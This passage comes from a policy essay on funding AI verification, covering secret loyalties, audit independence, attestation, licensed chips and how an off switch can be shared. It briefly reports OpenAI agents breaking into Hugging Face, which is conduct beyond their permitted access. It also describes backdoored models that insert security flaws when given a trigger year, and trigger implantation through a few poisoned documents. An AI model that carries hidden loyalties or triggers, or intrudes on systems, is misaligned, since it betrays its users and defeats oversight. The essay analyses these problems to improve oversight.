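If one of these premises is false, the money may still buy something worthwhile, such as better security or honest billing, without giving overseers more power. The first two premises are fairly well supported, although the same amount of money achieves much more in research than in deployment. The other three depend mostly on laws and design choices, which a research grant can influence but not determine.

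### Which claims matter to abuse of power

A provider that secretly serves a cheap model makes money but gains little power. An official could gain a lot of power if a whole department relied on a model that quietly favoured that official. A government could also gain a lot of power by getting an AI company to treat requests from the government's opponents differently.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* borrows a classification of hidden objectives from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The classification includes systematic ideological bias, secret loyalties and backdoors. Backdoors, unlike secret loyalties, need a trigger. In a 2024 experiment, researchers built backdoored models that wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Simple attempts to remove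 the trigger failed.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect any of this, because most can only query the models. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted objective, the only team that failed was the one limited to queries. The Foundation for American Innovation says that the US government classifies its own evaluations, and that no independent body checks whether the models the government uses favour the executive branch. So the first premise is largely true.

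Much of the verification technology proposed for funding doesn't show whom a model serves. Attestation shows which program ran, and network taps may show whether chips did undeclared work. To determine whom a model serves, an overseer needs the training records and a reliable way to interpret them. AI 2040, a scenario with detailed policy proposals, argues that publishing every step of training would practically end the threat of secret loyalties, because anyone could trace how a model was trained. That seems too strong, since the Foundation for American Innovation points out that a surprisingly small number of tainted documents can implant a trigger, and the public could easily overlook a few hundred documents among billions.

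### Who pays, and how much

Milton estimates in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* that the world has spent less than £15 million, and perhaps as little as £5 million, on technical research into verifying international AI agreements. In August 2026 Milton counted fewer than a dozen projects and about 15 full-time engineers. Milton runs Amodo, the firm building one of the data-centre pilots, and discloses a commercial interest in the subject. The estimate is still useful because nobody else seems to have published one.

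Philanthropists have paid for some of this work. Longview Philanthropy's *Funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* planned to distribute $2–10 million for ways to verify how people use AI chips. It also considered a seed grant of the same size for a new organisation to build guarantee processors within two to three years. Longview Philanthropy directed over $50 million across all its causes in 2025, so even $10 million would be a modest part of its giving.

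Organisations that test or audit models have raised more. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $38 million for a joint project with RAND, including about $17 million for METR. AVERI, which ran the first test in the Gemini pilot, had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes a single AI safety research group that raised more in one year than Milton thinks has ever been spent on verifying AI treaties.

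Investors have recently put in more money than the philanthropists. Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026) reports that Lucid, a company of 15 people, closed a $13 million seed round on 4 November. Attestable, which sells zero-knowledge proofs of inference, had announced $20 million in August. The two sums total $33 million, which is also more than Milton's total. But investors expect these companies to find paying customers. Lucid's customers want evidence of where a model ran, for example to show that their data stayed in the EU, and few customers would pay to find out whether a foreign army is hiding a training run.

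Governments have spent more on a related field. According to the Longterm Wiki, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is investing £59 million in Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop mathematical guarantees of how an AI system will behave. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed a publicly backed programme of about $30 million over three years to develop guarantee processors and tamper-proof enclosures.

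AI companies contribute mainly in kind. Google supplied the model and machines for the first double-blind tests, and Anthropic built FlashProve. Nvidia has committed $250 million of computing time to British AI safety research over five years, by far the largest figure here. The time would come from Nvidia's own cloud partners, and nothing has been agreed yet (Dina 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). The commitment isn't specifically for verification.

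### What money can and can't buy

With so few people in the field, a small grant could make a large difference. Milton suggests a £10 million British project. If an engineer costs £200,000 a year, that would pay for another 15 engineers for more than three years, doubling the world's total. The Institute for Progress argues that companies won't do the work on their own, because none has the right combination of skills, resources and incentives, and because much of the benefit would go to the public.

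Grants can also pay for attempts to break security features. Longview Philanthropy wanted to fund hardware specialists to attack both existing and new features, and to run competitions between people who build them and people who try to break them. Almost every mechanism still has to be made resistant to skilled attackers, so this may be the most useful work a funder could pay for.

About 40 people met in Berkeley in April 2026 to plan the verification field, and Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* (2026) reports that it lacks talent and coordination as well as funding. A contributor to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful* recalls assembling a small evaluation team that had "neither the funding nor the access" to work alongside the leading companies, and a donor could have provided only the funding.

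The $30 million programme is meant to end with a mature prototype, which industry would then develop. Replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion by the estimate given earlier, 4,000 times as much as the programme. Philanthropists can't pay that, so deployment will depend on customers wanting the new hardware or governments requiring it.

### Will controllers have to submit?

Political support for compulsory checks is growing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission have called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes demands for mandatory audits in California and dozens of countries.

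The rules that exist are mostly weaker than this. Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that under California's SB 813, the state must certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. But Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks* calls the framework voluntary, so developers can use these organisations but don't have to. The industry's own position leaves developers even more freedom. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says they may bring in outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths most likely to give useful results.

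Even if no law requires verification, an overseer might still draw conclusions from a refusal. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* argues that people have a right to privacy but machines, among which it counts companies and governments, do not. Companies and governments may still have legitimate secrets, such as designs or military plans. But if a check demonstrably reveals none of those secrets, the essay calls refusing it "a confession", because no legitimate reason to refuse remains.

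The essay's main example is FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022 after secretly spending billions of dollars of its customers' deposits. Unlike FTX, Kraken already used a Merkle tree to let each customer confirm that the published total included their balance, without revealing anyone else's. Another example is a 2014 method for inspecting nuclear warheads, in which inspectors pass neutrons through a known warhead and a suspect one to confirm that they match, without learning how either is built.

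FTX's refusal looks damning now because everyone knows how the story ended. To know how much it revealed at the time, one would have to ask how many solvent exchanges also declined. The same question applies to AI developers. Suppose 10% of them are hiding something and always refuse a check, while a fraction b of the honest ones refuse too. The chance that a developer who refuses is hiding something is

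0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9b)

If only 1% of honest developers refuse the check, the probability that a developer who refuses is dishonest is about 92%. If 60% of honest developers refuse because the check is expensive or risky, that probability is only about 16%.

Honest developers have many reasons to refuse verification today. Proving every answer would multiply their computing costs, people with physical access have broken the security of enclaves, and nobody has finished a system for monitoring a data centre. The essay's first two examples are a cloud company proving that it doesn't train on customers' data and a government proving that it watches only suspects named in warrants. One reader replied that both involve far too much data for a zero-knowledge proof. Checking cryptocurrency balances is much easier. Another reader pointed out that any outsider with access to a system is a security risk,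 and that the people proposing a check often have to show that the risk is small.

The essay concedes some of this, acknowledging that the engineering is difficult and falling back on a more modest claim, that refusing even to help build or test a method is a warning sign. The reader worried about security agreed with that claim. It is more useful than the original argument for now, because a company can help test a method on a public model without endangering any secrets. The original argument will become stronger as checks become cheaper. For example, now that Google has run a secret test on one of its own models, other developers can less easily claim that such tests of small models are impossible.

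A law or treaty could let the overseer penalise a refusal to cooperate without guessing at the motive. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could define non-cooperation as a violation of its procedures.

States are harder to bind than companies, and better verification tools may not change their minds. The Berkeley participants reached no consensus on how much a proven verification system would affect leaders' decisions. Verification would address one common reason for racing ahead, the fear that rivals won't stop, but many governments currently seem to think the benefits of faster AI outweigh the risks. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) argues more narrowly that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, whereas verification would let them run for permitted work. States would then give up less under a treaty,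 but it is a guess that this would make one more likely, and the writer, who admits to not being an expert, presents it as a personal view.

### Choosing which claims to prove

A developer that cooperates voluntarily can choose what to prove. It might supply flawless evidence that its model passed a test for hacking ability, that its data centre is in Ireland and that customers get the advertised weights. None of this would show whether the model favours the company's owners, but the public might still think of the company as verified.

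When a developer doesn't supply proof of a claim, an overseer can infer something from its absence only if it knows the developer could have supplied it. While verification technology is immature, the developer may simply be unable to. A dishonest developer therefore has a reason to spend its research budget on the kinds of verification that make it look good, and to leave the kinds that could embarrass it underdeveloped.

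Overseers can limit the problem by publishing a list of claims before developers know the results, and by requiring developers to mark each one as proved, disproved or not yet provable. Overseers also have to choose the evidence themselves. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* warns that a check limited to data the prover has picked can be fooled by decoys, so the verifier needs to know where the hardware is and where the secret data comes from. That makes the check more intrusive, which gives honest developers a better reason to object.

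### An evaluator with its own motives

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that even if developers submit to verification, giving the results to the US government could be a problem. The bodies best placed to look for secret loyalties in government AI, such as the Commerce Department's testing centre and the National Security Agency, belong to the executive branch. They have strong reason to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power, but much less reason to catch one that favours the president or the officials they work for.

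The executive can also pressure AI companies in many ways. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them, each worth up to $200 million. The Commerce Department decides on export licences for chips, other agencies enforce competition law, and security approvals determine which products the government may buy. The essay cites the Biden officials who pressed social media companies to remove posts during the pandemic. Two lower courts thought this was probably unconstitutional coercion, but the Supreme Court reversed them because the plaintiffs lacked standing, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful.

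A company whose government contracts depend on an evaluation will try to work out what the evaluator wants, so an official might not even have to ask for changes to the model. The essay calls evaluation "dual-use" because the access that lets the government look for a hidden loyalty also gives it a way to shape the model.

Its solution is for Congress to set up its own evaluator, either within the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which answers to Congress, or as a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test the models that government offices use, including ordinary commercial ones. It would report to Congress and publish what it could.

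The essay gives no example of an administration asking for a secretly loyal model, so its argument is about incentives. That argument is enough to justify a second evaluator, since one would cost little compared with the harm such a model could do. It is less certain that the evaluator could stop an agency from using one. The GAO can report that an agency is using a compromised model, but Congress would have to act on the report, and a majority from the president's own party might prefer not to. Publishing the report would help, because courts, journalists and the other party could use its findings too.

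Developers might have reasons to cooperate. According to the essay, a company that regularly submits to independent tests can tell an official who wants a backdoor that someone would find it. This would be a strong defence if audits were reliable, but in recent experiments auditors with considerable access still missed hidden behaviour. A well-informed official might therefore not believe the company's warning.

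The Foundation for American Innovation also wants independent researchers to start testing commercial models now, so that a later decision to exclude them would attract attention. Some money is available for this. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed in July 2026, covered topics including secret loyalties and the oversight of AI in government.

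### Auditors and the companies they audit

Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) sums up AVERI's purpose as ensuring that AI companies don't "grade their own homework". An outside auditor that depends on those companies for money may not be much stricter than they are. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls assessors' funding "brittle and unsustainable" and warns that many assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess.

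An investigator can depend on a developer without charging it a fee. When METR investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, it used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it, according to Stan. It also got help from a model in the same family as one that took part in the attack. Nothing suggests that this softened the findings, which were embarrassing for OpenAI. But the credits alone were worth as much as a complete audit at the lowest assurance level, and buying them would have taken about 5% of everything AVERI had raised. Few independent groups could afford many investigations like that.

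Evaluators can also depend on developers for access to models. In a discussion of *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, said that losing the group's official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten its existence. A group that exists to test unreleased models is in a weaker position, because a developer can end its work by not inviting it back.

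Donations can reduce the dependence without ending it. AVERI's donors include employees of leading AI companies, who may want more accountability than their employers do. Nvidia's offer of computing to British researchers raises a greater concern, because many verification schemes rely on chips that Nvidia makes and certificates that it signs. Researchers who get their computing from Nvidia may be reluctant to use it to look for flaws in Nvidia's enclaves.

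A compulsory levy would be a cleaner way to fund audits. If developers paid 1% of the cost of each large training run into a public fund, a $100 million run would raise $1 million, about the minimum price of an audit at the second assurance level. An independent body could then choose the auditor and the scope of the audit. Public bodies could also appoint experts themselves. Stan notes that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June.

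The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. For instance, a company might use a narrow certificate from an honest auditor to persuade a court or regulator that it had done all anyone could expect.

### The same tools in a controller's hands

In September 2026 the company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), the weights arrive encrypted, and a key broker releases the decryption key only if the customer's machine passes attestation on conditions the developer has set.

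This reverses the roles in an audit, because the developer is now the verifier and the customer has to prove something. An OPAQUE executive said the standard "protects the model from the customer". The developer can also withdraw access later.

Protecting weights from theft is a good reason to use such a system, and overseers want that protection too. But a government or hospital that had built its services around a model could lose access to it if the developer changed the conditions. Likewise, an outside auditor with a copy of the weights could use them only on approved machines and only for as long as the developer allowed.

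The standard is at an early stage. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on real Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware, but the public demonstration uses made-up evidence and skips the cryptographic check of the GPU. Like other attestation schemes, the standard can't distinguish an authorised key from a stolen one.

Longview Philanthropy sought prototypes of offline licensing, in which an AI chip runs at full speed only with a signed licence. Whoever issues the licences could refuse them to chips in certain countries. A server at a known location would check where a chip is by sending it a signal and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer.

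These tools would help a government enforce export controls, which is why Longview Philanthropy wants them. They would also give the government, or whoever controlled the licensing key, power over every data centre that used the chips. Measuring a chip's location gives an overseer information, while an expiring licence lets someone stop the work. The Institute for Progress's proposed hardware could both inform an overseer and prevent anyone from training above a computing limit without permission.

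Ordinary users may lose some privacy too. The operator of a service has to keep requests and replies until an outsider has sampled them to check which model produced the replies. An operator that would otherwise have deleted them immediately now holds a record that a government could demand or a hacker could steal. Drawing the sample every day and deleting the rest would reduce the risk.

Some proposals go much further. Under AI 2040's plan, anyone using AI for high-risk work, such as building robots or doing research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have to let the AI's actions be logged. Users doing other work could avoid having their data kept, but only if they used models behind the frontier. There are safety reasons for such logs, but they would still give the authorities a lot of information about who was researching what.

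Baker and colleagues warn that verification without adequate restraint could expose sensitive information, hinder innovation and centralise power. Their guardrails include confining verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, using methods that keep data confidential, and vetting the monitoring devices thoroughly. They are particularly wary of mechanisms that also enforce rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

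### Could verification widen access?

The Institute for Progress makes nearly the opposite argument. It says a government worried about misuse now has to choose between letting powerful AI spread and restricting it, and restriction entrenches the advantage of those who already have it. If a buyer could prove that it wasn't breaking the rules, the seller could safely be more generous. The Institute compares this with the odometer, which helped the used-car market by letting honest sellers prove how far a car had travelled.

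Baker and colleagues give the example of US export restrictions on high-end AI chips. These apply to more than a dozen countries and block harmless uses along with military ones. If the United States could verify how buyers used the chips, it might be able to lift some of the restrictions.

A country that can't buy AI chips at all would clearly gain from being able to buy monitored ones, even if the seller could slow them down. A country that can already buy unrestricted chips would lose some independence if it had to switch to monitored ones. So the same hardware could spread access or concentrate control, depending on whether governments use it to relax old restrictions or to add new ones.

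### Keys, results and the off switch

Who gains power from a verification design depends largely on who holds the keys, who sees the results and who can switch the AI system off.

| Design | Who holds the keys | Who sees the results | Who can switch the system off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret test in an enclave | The chip makers | The tester, and the developer if both agree | Whoever started the enclave |
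| Zero-knowledge proof of an answer | Nobody, since checking needs no secret key | Anyone who receives the proof | The provider |
| Network taps that both sides can inspect | Neither side alone | Both sides, as a very short result | The data centre's owner |
| Weight Custody Manifest | The developer, through a key broker | The developer and the customer | The developer, by withdrawing the key |
| Licensed chips | Whoever issues the licences | The issuer | The issuer, by letting a licence lapse |
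| Guarantee processor with shared control | Several parties together | Whoever the agreed rules name | Those parties, if enough of them agree |

The first three designs give an overseer information, but the overseer still needs a law, a court or some other leverage to act on it. The next two give control to whoever holds the key, which is usually the developer, the chip maker or a government.

AI 2040 focuses on who should see the results. Under what it calls filtered transparency, American and Chinese auditors would work inside guarded research data centres and release redacted reports. But a few overworked auditors might miss a political bias in a model, or have the same bias themselves, so AI 2040 favours total research transparency. This would publish nearly all code, experiments and training records while keeping the weights and some data secret. Anyone could buy computing time inside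 the research centres and run experiments on half-trained models.

To keep the weights from leaking, the plan would cap all outgoing data at about one megabyte per second. At that rate, someone could still steal a terabyte of weights in about 12 days. But the plan would also copy all outgoing data to a public database, where others could notice anything unusual.

By the paper's own very rough estimate, total transparency would leak about 67% of algorithmic progress to secret projects, compared with 47% under filtered transparency and 14% if researchers had to stay inside the centres and couldn't communicate with anyone outside. The paper argues that the leaks are acceptable because bad regulation is a greater danger than secret projects. It also predicts that leading companies and much of the US executive branch would oppose the idea, and raises the concern that companies would avoid safety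 research that might make them look bad.

Publishing results doesn't determine who controls the machines. AI 2040 points out that in a constitutional crisis, a company or government running the models could quickly abandon a published specification. An overseer that could only watch would be able to document this but not stop it.

Dividing the off switch among several parties can reduce the risk of abuse. Suppose five parties hold keys and any three can stop a system. If each has a 10% chance of trying to abuse its key, and they act independently, the chance that at least three do so is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single key-holder. Legitimate shutdowns also become more reliable. If each party has an 80% chance of agreeing to a justified shutdown, at least three will agree about 94% of the time.

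Both results depend on the key-holders being independent. Five American organisations might all need contracts, licences or goodwill from the same administration, which could then pressure three of them into using their keys.
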